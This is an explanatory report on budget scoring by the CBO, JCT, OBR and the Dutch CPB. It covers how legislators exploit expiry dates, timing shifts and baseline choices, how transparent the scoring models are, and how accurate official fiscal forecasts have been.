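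Governments can reduce the power of the OBR's forecasts without touching its independence. With headroom of £50 billion, most forecast revisions would not change whether the Chancellor met the fiscal rule, so the forecast would matter less to policy. Building that headroom would mean higher taxes or lower spending now, which is why Chancellors keep choosing thin margins. In April 2026 the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee warned that small margins encourage speculation and a preoccupation with the headroom figure (Wired-Gov, *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published*). The Future Governance Forum's *Do the UK's fiscal rules need to change?* would go further and replace fixed numerical targets with decisions that rely more on judgement. That would give ministers more freedom but leave the OBR without a clear standard to judge them against.

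## How politicians game scoring conventions

Budget limits apply to a bill's score, so a sponsor whose bill is over the limit can either cut its cost or redesign it so that the same cost produces a smaller score. Redesigning is often easier because scoring conventions leave some costs out. CBO's estimates omit interest on the added debt, costs that fall after the budget window, and the possible cost of renewing a tax cut that is due to expire. Drafters who move a cost into one of these categories don't have to offset it.

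The conventions are public, and Congress wrote many of them. Drafters can test their ideas on CBO in private. In *Strengthening the Congressional Budget Office Will Improve Cost Estimates*, testimony for the research arm of the National Taxpayers Union, Brady says that lawmakers use their knowledge of the rules to get a favourable score before they unveil a bill. CBO's analysts can get every number right and still publish a score far below what the policy will probably cost.

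### Expiry dates

A tax cut of $100 billion a year is scored as costing $1 trillion over ten years. If the law ends the cut after five years, the score falls to $500 billion, even if everyone who votes for it intends to renew it. Sponsors usually use the lower score to make the annual cut bigger. Under a $500 billion limit, a permanent cut could be at most $50 billion a year, but a cut that expires after five years could be $100 billion a year.

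In the 1990s Congress put expiry dates mainly on minor tax provisions, such as a credit for business research, and renewed them each time. In 2001 it put one on an entire tax programme, which cut income tax rates and increased the child credit, among other changes. The estimated cost was about $1.35 trillion up to 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expiration of the 2001 Through 2006 Tax Cuts*. The whole programme would expire by the end of 2010, and the old tax rates would then return.

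The Congressional Research Service attributes the expiry date to the Byrd rule's limit on deficits beyond the budget window. *Sunsets in the Tax Code* (Gale and Orszag 2003) argues that this explanation is incomplete. The rule would have allowed the cuts to last until September 2011, but Congress ended them nine months earlier, partly to fit more tax cuts under its ten-year limit. Sixty senators could also have waived the rule, but the cuts did not have that much support.

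In 2003, key Republican senators refused to vote for any tax cut scored at more than $350 billion. To stay within that limit, Congress set the bill's larger child credit to expire after 2004 and its lower taxes on dividends and capital gains after 2008. Gale and Orszag calculated that the bill would cost $1.09 trillion through 2013 if Congress extended everything in it. The Speaker of the House, Dennis Hastert, told reporters that "it could end up being a trillion-dollar bill, because this stuff is extendable".

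Expiry dates can be good policy. A temporary tax break for investment may work better than a permanent one, because firms bring projects forward to qualify for it. An expiry date also makes a later Congress review the policy. Gale and Orszag accepted both arguments in principle but did not think either explained the expiry dates in the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, whose supporters wanted to make them permanent.

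CBO had to assume that the tax cuts would expire, so it also published projections for an alternative fiscal scenario, in which Congress kept the tax cuts and cancelled several other scheduled changes. In January 2012 CBO projected that deficits would average 1.5 per cent of national output over the following decade under current law, and 5.4 per cent under the alternative scenario. Readers could compare the two to see how much the official projection depended on tax rises that might never happen.

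The warning did not make the tax rises more likely. In 2010 Congress postponed them for two years, and at the start of 2013 it made the lower rates permanent for income under $400,000, as the Economic Policy Institute's *CBO report shows two vastly different baselines moving closer together* recounts. CBO's *The “Fiscal Cliff” Deal* (2013) explains that the tax rises and spending cuts scheduled by then would together probably have caused a recession. The lawmakers who set the expiry date in 2001 had left their successors to choose between a very expensive renewal and a sudden shock to the economy.

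Congress used the same technique in its 2025 reconciliation act. New tax breaks for tips, overtime pay and car loan interest end after 2028, as does an extra deduction for older people. At Congress's request, CBO estimated the effect of making ten of the temporary provisions permanent. The act's cost through 2034, including interest, would rise from $4.1 trillion to about $5 trillion, according to the American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, an outside group, gave a higher estimate of $5.5 trillion in *What's In the One Big Beautiful Bill Act?*.

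### Shifting costs and receipts in time

A bill can also score well if its revenue arrives inside the budget window and its costs come later. The Community Living Assistance Services and Supports (CLASS) programme, part of the 2010 health law, was to sell workers voluntary insurance against the cost of long-term care. Members would generally have to pay premiums for five years before they could claim anything. CBO (2009) estimated the cash flows for the Senate's version:

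| $ billion | 2010–14 | 2015–19 | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums collected | 29.6 | 58.0 | 87.6 |
| Benefits paid | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Administration | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Savings in Medicaid | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Reduction in the deficit | 28.7 | 43.8 | 72.5 |

A private insurer would treat most of that $72.5 billion as a reserve, because it would owe the money to members who later became disabled. The federal budget records cash as it comes in and goes out, so the reserve looked like a saving. CLASS accounted for about $70 billion of the health law's projected deficit reduction of more than $130 billion.

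In July 2009 CBO warned that the programme's effects after the first ten years could be quite different. In November it estimated that the programme would reduce deficits by less in its second decade and add tens of billions of dollars to them in each decade after that. The later deficit increases would occur even if premiums covered all the benefits over 75 years, as the law required. The plan relied on interest from its reserve, which would be held in government bonds. The government would be paying that interest to itself, so it would bring in no new money when benefits fell due.

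Supporters fairly replied that any long-term insurance collects premiums before it pays claims, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argued that the later deficits would be small. Congress had also excluded CLASS from its pay-as-you-go calculation, so the reserve could not offset other spending under that rule. But the law's headline saving, the figure that voters and wavering members heard, still included the money.

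CLASS never sold a policy. It had to accept every eligible worker who applied, and CBO had warned that the programme might attract too many people who expected to need care. In October 2011 the health department announced that it saw no workable way to run CLASS.

Until then, repeal would have been scored as losing more than $80 billion, which BenefitsPRO (2011), a trade publication, describes as a major obstacle for opponents of CLASS. The announcement came on a Friday, and CBO's *The CLASS Long-Term Care Insurance Program* (2011), published the following Monday, says that repeal would from then on score at zero. Congress repealed the programme in January 2013 (Colello and Mulvey, 2013, *Community Living Assistance Services and Supports (CLASS)*). CBO's public warnings had been correct, but they concerned the 2030s, and Congress was voting on a ten-year total.

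Smaller timing shifts are common. In 2021 Congress cancelled automatic Medicare cuts due the next year, and paid for this by extending the cuts to 2030 and 2031. Brady reports that the law increased spending by $7.1 billion in 2022, while its main savings came eight or nine years later, just inside the window. In the score, a dollar saved in 2031 cancels a dollar spent in 2022, although the government must borrow the money in between. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, borrowing $7.1 billion for eight years would cost about $2.6 billion.

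Brady wants CBO to include interest in every score, which would make such swaps less attractive. CBO told Congress in January 2026 that this would often take little extra work, but that the Budget Committees would have to order the change for estimates used in enforcement. Until they do, CBO offers an online calculator and estimates the interest separately when Congress asks.

### Switching the baseline

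The individual tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire after 2025. Extending them would cost trillions of dollars against a current-law baseline but nothing against a current-policy baseline, which assumes that today's tax rates continue. Senate Republicans used the current-policy baseline for their 2025 reconciliation bill.

CBO published both estimates, on 28 and 29 June. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) reports that the Senate bill would add nearly $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years relative to current law, but reduce them by $507.6 billion relative to current policy. The tax rates, benefits and other provisions were the same in both estimates. The Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025) gives the figures for the final law. The table also includes the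 Finance Committee's part of the bill, which contained the tax cuts.

| Effect on deficits, 2025–34 | Against current law | Against current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, June 2025 | +$3.3 trillion | −$0.5 trillion |
| Finance Committee's part, June 2025 | +$3.5 trillion | −$0.3 trillion |
| Law as enacted, July 2025 | +$3.4 trillion | −$0.4 trillion |

The choice of baseline decided whether the bill could pass with 51 votes. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, asked CBO whether the Finance Committee's part of the bill would add more than $1.5 trillion to deficits, the most that the budget resolution allowed, and whether it would add to deficits after 2034, which the Byrd rule restricts. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) answers yes to both questions, using CBO's own baseline. A footnote to each answer says that the answer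 is no on the Senate chairman's baseline.

Republicans based their legal case on the Budget Committee's authority over the estimates the Senate uses to enforce its budget limits. The 2025 budget resolution also let the committee's chairman, Lindsey Graham, adjust the baseline for current tax policy, as CBO (2025) notes in its score of the Senate bill. Joint Committee on Taxation staff then treated 26 provisions of the 2017 act as if they would continue.

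Democrats replied that the 1985 budget law already specifies how to project expiring taxes, and that a chairman cannot set a law aside. They also argued that the Byrd rule would mean little if the majority could declare that renewing a tax cut costs nothing. No earlier reconciliation bill had used such a baseline, according to Fortune (2025). The Republican majority upheld Graham's authority in a party-line vote. Courts generally let each chamber interpret its own procedures, so the vote settled the question.

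The switch was particularly useful because Congress had already used the current-law baseline once. If Congress passes the $100 billion-a-year tax cut with a five-year expiry date, it scores $500 billion. If Congress then renews it for another five years against a current-policy baseline, the renewal scores zero. The government has given up $1,000 billion over ten years, but only half of that appeared in a score used to enforce a limit. The 2025 law went further by using both methods at once. It counted the old tax cuts as permanent, so renewing them scored zero, and counted the new ones for tips and overtime as temporary, which lowered their score.

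CBO could not stop Graham from choosing his baseline, but it published its own figure a day later and so made sure news reports led with a $3.3 trillion increase. The bill still became law because the Senate used the figure based on Graham's baseline to judge the objections the bill had to survive.

### Promises the scorer must accept

British governments have used their own stated policy in a similar way. Fuel duty, the tax on petrol and diesel, is officially supposed to rise with inflation every year. From 2011 to 2025 every Chancellor cancelled or postponed the rise, and in 2022 Rishi Sunak also cut the rate by 5p a litre, supposedly for one year. He and his successors kept extending the cut. Each time, the government said the normal increases would resume later.

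The OBR has to base its forecast on the government's stated policy, even when another policy is more likely, so the forecast includes revenue from fuel duty increases that hardly anyone expects. Fuel duty brings in roughly £24 billion a year. If inflation runs at 3 per cent, five annual increases would add almost £4 billion to that, about a quarter of the government's headroom in October 2026. The 5p cut in fuel duty is even more convenient for a Chancellor. Extending it for a year costs money in that year, but the fiscal rule tests a later year, when the cut has officially ended.

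The OBR has repeatedly warned that fuel duty is a risk to its forecast and shown how much revenue would be lost if the freeze continued. Before each Budget, journalists now expect the government to cancel the planned rise. The warnings have made the practice well known without ending it, perhaps because far more people notice a higher price at the pump than a slightly unrealistic forecast.

Plans for public spending can be just as unrealistic. Before the 2024 election, the Conservative government planned to increase day-to-day spending by about 1 per cent a year after inflation from 2025. It had promised more than that for health and some other services, so the rest would have faced real-terms cuts. It had not said which, because it had set no departmental budgets for those years. In January 2024 Richard Hughes, then chair of the OBR, told a House of Lords committee that calling the plans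 a "work of fiction" was generous, since somebody had at least bothered to write a work of fiction. The OBR nonetheless had to use the total in its forecast.

This warning had more effect than those about fuel duty. It became one of the most quoted remarks of the pre-election debate on tax and spending. The incoming Labour government raised planned spending by about £70 billion a year in its first Budget and committed to reviewing departmental budgets every two years. Regular reviews leave fewer years for which the Treasury can supply a convenient total without details. The last years of a forecast can still fall outside a review, and those years matter most for the fiscal rule.

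### Writing to the model

In the Netherlands, parties can design a whole manifesto around the scorer's methods. Since 1986 the Dutch fiscal office, the CPB, has analysed the manifestos of parties that ask it to. A party submits a detailed list of measures in confidence, and can change them after the CPB sends back preliminary results. The CPB then publishes the results for all the parties together, a few weeks before the vote. The results show the effects on the deficit, household incomes, employment and the long-run sustainability of the public finances.

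Scoring makes campaigns more honest in one respect, since a party that promises a tax cut has to say how it will pay for it. But parties also learn which policies score well. In the CPB's models, lower benefits lead more people to work in the long run, so a party can improve its employment figure by trimming benefits. Better schools may raise productivity decades later, but the amount is hard to measure, so education spending counts mainly as a cost. A party that wants to spend more on schools has to accept a worse result or find the money elsewhere.

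Tuning a programme in this way can be legitimate, because if the model is right about benefits and work, the party learns something true about its policy. But every party adjusts to the same equations, so an error in the model can spread into several manifestos at once, and the resulting coalition may write it into law.

The CPB limits the problem by rejecting measures that it considers unworkable and by publishing many results, so no single ranking determines a winner. However, participation is voluntary. In 2023 Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom won the most seats without submitting its programme. New Social Contract, a new party whose leader, Pieter Omtzigt, had criticised politicians' reliance on economic models, also stayed out and came fourth. Voters evidently did not punish either party much for lacking CPB figures.

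### Should the scorer be free to ignore the rules?

A scorer with more discretion could defeat most of these techniques. It could assume that Congress will renew a popular tax cut, or that a Chancellor will freeze fuel duty again. Brady wants CBO to use a current-policy baseline because Congress routinely extends policies that are due to expire.

The American tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 give a rough measure of how much accuracy the fixed convention lost. In August 2012 CBO estimated that extending the expiring income and estate tax cuts and fixing a related problem in the tax code would cost about $4.5 trillion over ten years. The comparable parts of the deal Congress made a few months later cost about $3.9 trillion. Assuming that everything would continue would therefore have been off by about $0.6 trillion, while CBO's official assumption that everything would expire was off by about $3.9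 trillion.

But the better guess would have required CBO to predict the outcome of a political fight. Before the November 2012 election, nobody knew who would be president or whether the tax cuts for high earners would survive. Building either outcome into the baseline would have helped one side, because the baseline determines who appears to be raising taxes and who appears to be adding to the deficit. CBO avoids this by explicitly describing its baseline as a benchmark for measuring policy changes, not a forecast.

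Both parties have also argued for whichever baseline suited them. In January 2013 the White House (2013), under President Barack Obama, argued that current law gave an unrealistic picture of the tax deal and that current policy was the relevant comparison. Measured that way, it said, the deal reduced deficits by $737 billion. CBO's official estimate showed it adding nearly $4.0 trillion. Twelve years later Republicans made much the same argument for their own bill, and Democrats opposed it. A scorer free to choose its baseline would have had to take a side both times, but under a fixed rule it could cite the law instead.

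Critics of the current rules have a stronger point about consistency. The 1985 law tells CBO to assume that most large spending programmes will continue after they expire, but that most tax cuts will end on schedule. In CBO's January 2025 baseline, the first assumption added $1.8 trillion to projected spending over ten years, including $1.1 trillion for food benefits. Supporters of tax cuts can reasonably ask why renewing food benefits is scored as costing nothing when renewing a tax cut is scored as a cost.

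Either assumption could work if Congress applied it throughout a policy's life. If the scorer will later treat a tax cut as permanent, the first score should include its full ten-year cost, even if the bill has an expiry date. If the first score stops at the expiry date, the renewal should count as a new cost. In 2025 the Senate changed the assumption between the first vote and the renewal, which did more damage than applying either one consistently would have done.

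A scorer can reduce the harm without making political judgements by publishing a second figure according to a fixed rule. CBO already does something like this for many expiring spending programmes, giving the cost of renewal against current law as well as against its baseline. In 2003 Gale and Orszag asked CBO to add projections to every major budget analysis showing temporary tax cuts extended. If the second figure appeared automatically beside the first, members would see the cost of renewal before they voted for the original tax cut, and CBO would not have to guess whether they meant to renew it.

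## Published models and undisclosed ones

Anyone with a calculator can check CBO's estimate for the 2023 rail safety bill. CBO published the number of spills it expected and their average cost, so a reader who expects 120 spills a year instead of 80 can work out that the fund would pay out about $28 million a year instead of $18 million. Scores for major tax and health bills are much harder to check because they come from simulations that use confidential records and feed results from one model into another.

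An office can disclose more or less of its work, and each level lets an outsider check something more:

| What the office publishes | What an outsider can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The result only | Compare it with other estimates, and later with what happened | CBO's totals for annual spending bills before 2026 |
| The main assumptions | Dispute one of them and redo the rough arithmetic | CBO's rail safety estimate |
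| A written method | See which effects the office counted | CBO's life-cycle growth model |
| The equations | Trace how one assumption changes the answer | The OBR's macroeconomic model |
| Runnable code | Rerun the model, alter it and look for mistakes | CBO's tariff model |
| The data as well | Reproduce the published figure from start to finish | CBO's 2019 report on financial regulation |

Most small bills need only the second level. The higher levels matter for the few large scores that determine whether a bill can pass, and the models behind those scores are the hardest to make public.

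### What CBO has released

The law requires CBO to describe the basis of its cost estimates, and most estimates have a section that does so. For bills that provide annual funding, however, CBO published summary totals and gave the account-by-account figures mainly to committee staff. In *Answers to Questions for the Record Following a Hearing on Oversight* (2026), CBO promised to post the detailed figures for that year's bills, but only after the bills became law.

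CBO posts computer code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. It opened its page there in May 2020 and had four repositories, or project folders, by December 2023, according to CBO (2023). By April 2026 it had 25, as CBO (2026) reports in its annual review of its own transparency. Over eight days that February it had posted code for ten more models:

- Six deal with particular programmes or sources of money. They cover tariffs, Navy ship maintenance, Medicare's fees for doctors, penalties for breaking sanctions, Social Security's trust funds and sales from the national oil reserve.
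- Four deal with the economy or interest rates. They cover state unemployment, the effect of building permits on investment, the conversion of future sums into today's money, and the uncertainty in CBO's own economic forecast.

CBO had already released its models of business investment, taxes on capital and private health insurance premiums. Some of the 25 repositories only prepare Medicare and Medicaid data, so there are fewer models than repositories.

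CBO describes some other models without posting their code, including its life-cycle growth model, which estimates the long-run economic effects of tax and spending changes. According to CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record Following a Hearing* (2018), the agency also licenses forecasting models from two commercial firms and has bought access to actuaries' models of health insurance. *A Good Start*, an essay by longstanding critics of CBO, welcomes the new releases but points out that they are separate parts of a larger system. A reader can run the tariff model but cannot trace its output through CBO's wider projections to a final score.

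Confidentiality is the hardest obstacle to remove, because publishing a model can reveal secret data even if CBO withholds the data itself. Suppose a model calculates spending on a drug by subtracting a secret rebate from the list price and multiplying the result by the number of prescriptions. If the list price is publicly known to be $120, the number of prescriptions is known to be 1 million, and CBO has published a spending projection of $90 million, anyone with the formula can work out that the rebate is $30 per prescription. CBO says some of its models would let users work backwards like this to data that the law forbids it to disclose.

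CBO's other explanation is a lack of staff time. Its analysts constantly revise their models and build new ones every year, and they would have to prepare and document public versions as well. In November 2025 Swagel blamed the slow pace of releases on scoring that year's reconciliation bill. *How to reform the CBO and JCT*, an earlier essay in the same series, argues that this doesn't explain why CBO released so little the year before. CBO released the ten models three months after the hearing, so either the code needed less work than it had implied, or its analysts had spent the winter preparing it.

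### What the Joint Committee on Taxation withholds

CBO must use the Joint Committee on Taxation's figures for tax bills, so it cannot make those scores more open on its own. *(Un)Conventional Tax Scoring*, also from the critics' series, describes how the committee's staff produce them. The staff run confidential tax returns through a model written in FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s. The model handles mechanical choices, such as which of two deductions would save a taxpayer more. The staff estimate less predictable reactions separately, such as how many people will claim a new tax credit, then adjust the model's result by a dollar amount. Public documents give only examples of these adjustments.

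The staff also don't disclose their elasticities of taxable income, even on request. These numbers measure how much reported income changes when people keep a larger or smaller share of each extra dollar. The committee cites studies with values from 0.1 to 1.0 and uses its own value for each income bracket.

The choice of elasticity matters a great deal. Suppose people in the top bracket have $1,000 billion of income taxed at 37 per cent, and a bill raises the rate to 40 per cent. The amount they keep of each extra dollar falls from 63 cents to 60, a drop of 4.8 per cent. Multiplying 4.8 per cent by the elasticity gives the percentage fall in their taxable income.

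| Elasticity | Taxable income | Revenue at 40 per cent | Gain from the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reaction) | $1,000 billion | $400 billion | $30 billion |
| 0.1 | $995 billion | $398 billion | $28 billion |
| 1.0 | $952 billion | $381 billion | $11 billion |

The committee's values leave out changes in how much people work, so they may be well below 1.0, but outsiders can't tell. For dynamic scores, the staff combine three models of the economy. They publish the main parameters but choose the weights separately for each bill, without a public method, so an outsider with all three models still couldn't predict the result.

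The critics favour cuts in tax rates, which look cheaper if elasticities are high. But someone who suspects the committee's elasticities are already too high has the same reason to want them published.

### Rival models and borrowed code

The critics think this secrecy has encouraged outsiders to build their own models. These outsiders include the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, the Budget Lab at Yale and the Tax Foundation.

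A rival estimate is useful, but it cannot replace access to the official model. If Penn Wharton's figure for a tax bill is close to the official one, that is some reassurance. But if the two differ by $200 billion, a reader cannot tell whether one contains a mistake or they are based on different elasticities. Penn Wharton cannot rerun the official calculation to find out, because it has neither the committee's model nor its elasticities.

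Published code lets outsiders check a model more closely. Yale's Budget Lab used CBO's code for taxes on capital to build an open-source model that simulates how policy changes would affect revenue and the tax burden. A congressman asked CBO why it was not as open with the rest of its work. The Budget Lab was extending CBO's model more than auditing it, but anyone who reuses code has a reason to look for its faults.

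In a few cases anyone can reproduce an official result exactly. CBO has posted the code and data behind the central estimates for three illustrative policies in its 2019 report on financial regulation. Another repository lets anyone, including critics who doubt CBO's evaluations of its own accuracy, recalculate the forecast errors using baselines that go back to the mid-1980s.

### The OBR's model and its log of contacts

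The OBR forecasts the economy with a large model that the Treasury built in 1970 and the two bodies have maintained jointly since 2010. The OBR adjusts the model slightly at each forecast and puts the latest version online, according to the OBR's *Briefing papers*. A separate paper explains how the model works.

Downloading the model is not enough to reproduce the forecast. The three members of the Budget Responsibility Committee decide the forecast's main features, and the staff feed those judgements into the model. The OBR says that the model is not the ultimate source of the forecast. In 2025 the committee lowered its forecast of productivity growth, and anyone running the same model would have needed the new figure to get the new result.

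The OBR is less open about the models behind individual costings, which mostly belong to government departments. The Treasury publishes the final costings, and the OBR says in an annex whether it certified them. Even the OBR lacks free access to some government models. Under its 2025 agreement with the Treasury on sharing models, OBR (2025), access to one requires HMRC's consent, and the OBR has no immediate access to another, a simulation platform that includes a model of who chooses to work. The agreement provides for updated documentation of the shared models only "as time and resources allow".

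A published model also cannot show whether ministers pressured the forecasters. The OBR addresses this by keeping a log of its substantive contacts with ministers, their advisers and private offices, and opposition MPs. It has published the log since 2010 and now prints it at the front of each forecast report. OBR's *Log of substantive contact* (2020) gives each contact's date, participants and purpose, and whether it was a meeting or an email. The entries for 16 September 2020, for example, include Richard Hughes's introductory meeting with the Chancellor and an email with a note on the first draft of the economic forecast.

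The log can expose a meeting that a minister would rather not mention, but it shows almost nothing of what anyone said. It also omits most of the long exchanges over costings between the OBR and departmental officials. In December 2025 an MP asked for all correspondence between Rachel Reeves and the OBR's chair in the two months around the Budget, and a Treasury minister answered by pointing to the log (Parallel Parliament, *Office for Budget Responsibility*, 2025). Freedom of information requests can reveal more. In response to one, the OBR released partly redacted emails with the Treasury about when it would stop updating its forecast before the October 2021 Budget (OBR, *Freedom of Information Request*, 2021).

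British law requires an external review of the OBR at least every five years. Kevin Page, Canada's first Parliamentary Budget Officer, led the first one. *External review of the Office for Budget Responsibility* (Page, 2014) compared the OBR with the OECD's principles and found that it met every one on transparency, whether through law, formal agreements or its own practice. Those principles are fairly easy to meet, because they say an office should publish its reports, methods and underlying data, but not that it should show an outsider could use them to reproduce a costing.

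### The Show Your Work bills

Since 2017 Congressman Warren Davidson and Senator Mike Lee, both Republicans, have repeatedly introduced a CBO Show Your Work Act. The current version would require CBO to publish every model and data preparation routine it uses to estimate the effects of legislation. For each estimate, CBO would also have to disclose enough for outsiders to replicate it, according to Legilist's *CBO Show Your Work Act*. Where the law forbids releasing the data, CBO would instead list the variables, give summary statistics such as averages and correlations, and cite the law. Researchers could then build an artificial dataset with similar properties and at least check that the code runs.

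Lee (2019), in *Make CBO Show Their Work*, called CBO a "black box" and asked why the country's most influential economic modellers should be exempt when journals require academics to share their data. His main example was the 2009 stimulus. He said that CBO had predicted unemployment would fall from 9 to 6 per cent by 2012, but that it fell only to 7.8, and that nobody could find out why the forecast was wrong because CBO had never published its models. The code might have shown how CBO estimated the effect of spending on jobs, but it would have been less help if CBO had misjudged how deep the recession would be.

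Brady (2025), in *25 Reforms For Enhancing Transparency and Accountability at the Congressional Budget Office*, gives a more practical reason to require openness by law. CBO's openness depends on its director's attitude, and a law would still apply after the current director, Swagel, leaves.

CBO also wants its work to be replicable but says it has to weigh the effort against its other duties to Congress. It has suggested that Congress provide money specifically for transparency and give outside researchers more access to tax data. The critics would start with regular reports and with bills that cost more than perhaps 0.1 per cent of national output in any year, or roughly $28 billion in 2024. Few bills are that large, so this would answer much of the objection about workload.

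The current bill went to the House Budget Committee on 24 January 2025, and Congress Docket's *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2025) lists no action since. Even if the bill passes, the models behind the tax scores would stay undisclosed, because it does not cover the Joint Committee on Taxation.

### Would open models make gaming easier?

Suppose a new benefit would cost $10 billion a year if everyone eligible claimed it, and CBO's model uses a claim rate of 60 per cent, giving a score of $6 billion. Someone who reads the code may notice that this rate is fixed, whatever the application procedure. If they then add automatic enrolment to the bill, nearly everyone eligible will receive the benefit, but the model will still produce a score of $6 billion.

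Critics reply that committee staff already make small changes to a bill and ask CBO to score it again, hoping for a lower figure. They argue that publishing the models would save everyone time, let outsiders find the errors that drafters exploit, and help members whose requests CBO has no time to answer. They are partly right, since Dutch parties have tuned their programmes to the CPB's models using only preliminary results. But when a committee asks CBO to score a tenth version, the analyst sees all ten and can work out what the drafters are after. A lobbyist with the code could try thousands of versions in private and show CBO only the best.

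The safeguard is an analyst who reads the final bill, notices the automatic enrolment and overrides the 60 per cent. CBO and the Joint Committee's staff often make such judgements, using past experience, similar policies and experts' opinions to set a model's inputs or adjust its results when it leaves out something important. For example, they looked at states' past decisions to estimate how many would seek exemptions from federal health insurance rules. These judgements make a score harder to game, but published code does not contain them. An office can record and explain them afterwards, which would let outsiders challenge them without helping anyone predict them.

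*How to reform the CBO and JCT* also proposes a permanent ombudsman who would certify that both scorers were withholding only what the law protects. The public would still have to trust the ombudsman about the tax records, but the ombudsman would not have produced the score.

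## How accurate the scores are and whether independence reduces optimism

Publishing a model lets outsiders check how an office reached a figure, but they can only find out whether the figure was right by comparing it later with what happened. CBO and the OBR publish such comparisons every year.

### Two measures of error

Suppose a forecaster predicts government spending for three years, and the forecasts turn out 6 per cent too high, 3 per cent too low and 3 per cent too high.

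mean error = (6 − 3 + 3) ÷ 3 = 2 per cent

mean absolute error = (6 + 3 + 3) ÷ 3 = 4 per cent

The mean error measures bias, the tendency to miss in one direction. The mean absolute error measures the size of a typical miss, regardless of direction. A forecaster who is 10 per cent too high one year and 10 per cent too low the next has a mean error of zero but a mean absolute error of 10 per cent. Optimism shows up in the mean error, so a forecaster who isn't optimistic can still make large errors.

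CBO's revenue projections show little bias in the short term, but their typical error is larger. According to CBO's *Accuracy of Projections*, the mean error for the fiscal year after the projection is 1.2 per cent, a slight overestimate. In an evaluation of its projections since 1982, CBO put the mean absolute error, which ignores whether each error was too high or too low, at 4.9 per cent. The bias grows over longer periods, and six years into the projection CBO has overestimated revenue by 5.6 per cent on average.

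### CBO's record

CBO (2026) compared its June 2024 projections for the 2025 fiscal year with the actual figures:

| | Actual, 2025 | Error in the projection | Mean absolute error in past years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5,235 billion | 6% too low | 6% |
| Spending | $7,016 billion | 2% too low | 3% |
| Deficit | $1,782 billion | too high by 0.7% of national output | 1.1% of national output |

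The year was fairly typical except for tariffs. CBO had assumed that tariffs would stay the same, and projected $76 billion from customs duties. President Trump raised tariffs, and the duties brought in $195 billion. Excluding customs duties, the error in CBO's deficit projection shrinks from 0.7 to 0.3 per cent of national output. CBO still counts the unexpected tariff revenue as an error, because it finds the effects of executive decisions hard to separate from everything else.

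Before measuring the error in a projection, CBO adjusts the projection for the estimated effect of every law passed since it was made. In March 2020 it projected spending of $4,817 billion for 2021. Congress then passed pandemic relief that, by CBO's estimates, added $2,202 billion. CBO (2023) therefore compared actual spending of $6,827 billion with an adjusted projection of $7,018 billion, a miss of about 3 per cent. Without the adjustment, the miss would have been about 29 per cent. The adjustment is fair, since nobody asks CBO to predict legislation. But it means that CBO's accuracy reports mix errors in its scores of new laws with errors in its forecasts, and a reader can't separate the two.

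CBO has overestimated spending one year ahead about three-quarters of the time. All 16 of its spending projections for the eleventh year were too high, more than half of them by over 10 per cent, mostly because it expected higher interest rates. It has also overestimated revenue, so the two biases partly cancel out in its deficit projections. In 2019 CBO calculated that it had overestimated deficits one year ahead by an average of only 0.2 per cent of national output. Errors in individual years can be far larger. In May 2022 it underestimated the 2023 deficit by 3.9 per cent of national output because it projected too much revenue and too little spending.

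CBO (2024) found that its errors in near-term deficit projections were similar to the administration's, which suggests that independence may not make projections much more accurate. CBO has been slightly more accurate on spending, and it reported in 2017 that the White House had overestimated spending by more than CBO in all but one year since 2005. Optimism is an unlikely explanation for that error, because overestimating spending makes the projected deficit look worse.

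The comparison is weaker evidence against independence than it looks. The White House publishes data on its accuracy for only one year ahead, when existing laws already determine most spending, which leaves little room for optimism. It also knows that CBO will publish a rival figure within weeks, which may discourage it from being optimistic and so make the two offices' records more alike.

The gap is wider over longer periods, though it will be years before anyone knows which forecasts were closer. The White House budget office expects revenue to reach 18.6 per cent of national output by 2034, while CBO expects 17.7, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*. The president's economic advisers estimated that growth would recover more than half of the 2025 reconciliation act's $4.0 trillion conventional cost, so the act would add $1.8 trillion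 to deficits through 2034.

CBO (2025) also compares its economic forecasts, some from as early as 1976, with the administration's and with two surveys of private forecasters. Earlier editions found them all about equally accurate, with the biggest errors around the start and end of recessions. Private forecasters have no budget to defend, so the similarity suggests that CBO's economic errors come mostly from the difficulty of forecasting the economy.

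### The OBR's record

British borrowing in 2024–25 was £152 billion, compared with the £87 billion the OBR had forecast a year earlier (*Forecast evaluation report*, 2026). Spending was £64 billion higher than forecast. New policies, chiefly the larger departmental budgets in Labour's first Budget, explain £26 billion of that. Most of the rest came from higher inflation and interest rates, which raised the cost of government debt, and from errors in forecasting smaller items.

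The OBR's forecast for receipts was almost exactly right, but partly by luck. The economy added about £20 billion more to receipts than the OBR expected, and the OBR's tax models overestimated receipts by about the same amount.

The OBR also compares itself with the average outside forecaster:

| Per cent | Outcome | OBR, one year ahead | Outsiders, one year ahead | OBR, two years ahead | Outsiders, two years ahead |
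|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2024 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Inflation, 2024 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Borrowing as a share of national output, 2024–25 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

In its two-year-ahead forecasts, the OBR was too optimistic about both growth and inflation, while outside forecasters were nearly right. The OBR attributes this to its failure to foresee how long inflation would last after the 2022 energy price shock. Both the OBR and outside forecasters missed borrowing by a wide margin. The outside forecasters did little better than the OBR, even though they were free to disbelieve the Conservatives' implausible spending plans, which the OBR had to accept.

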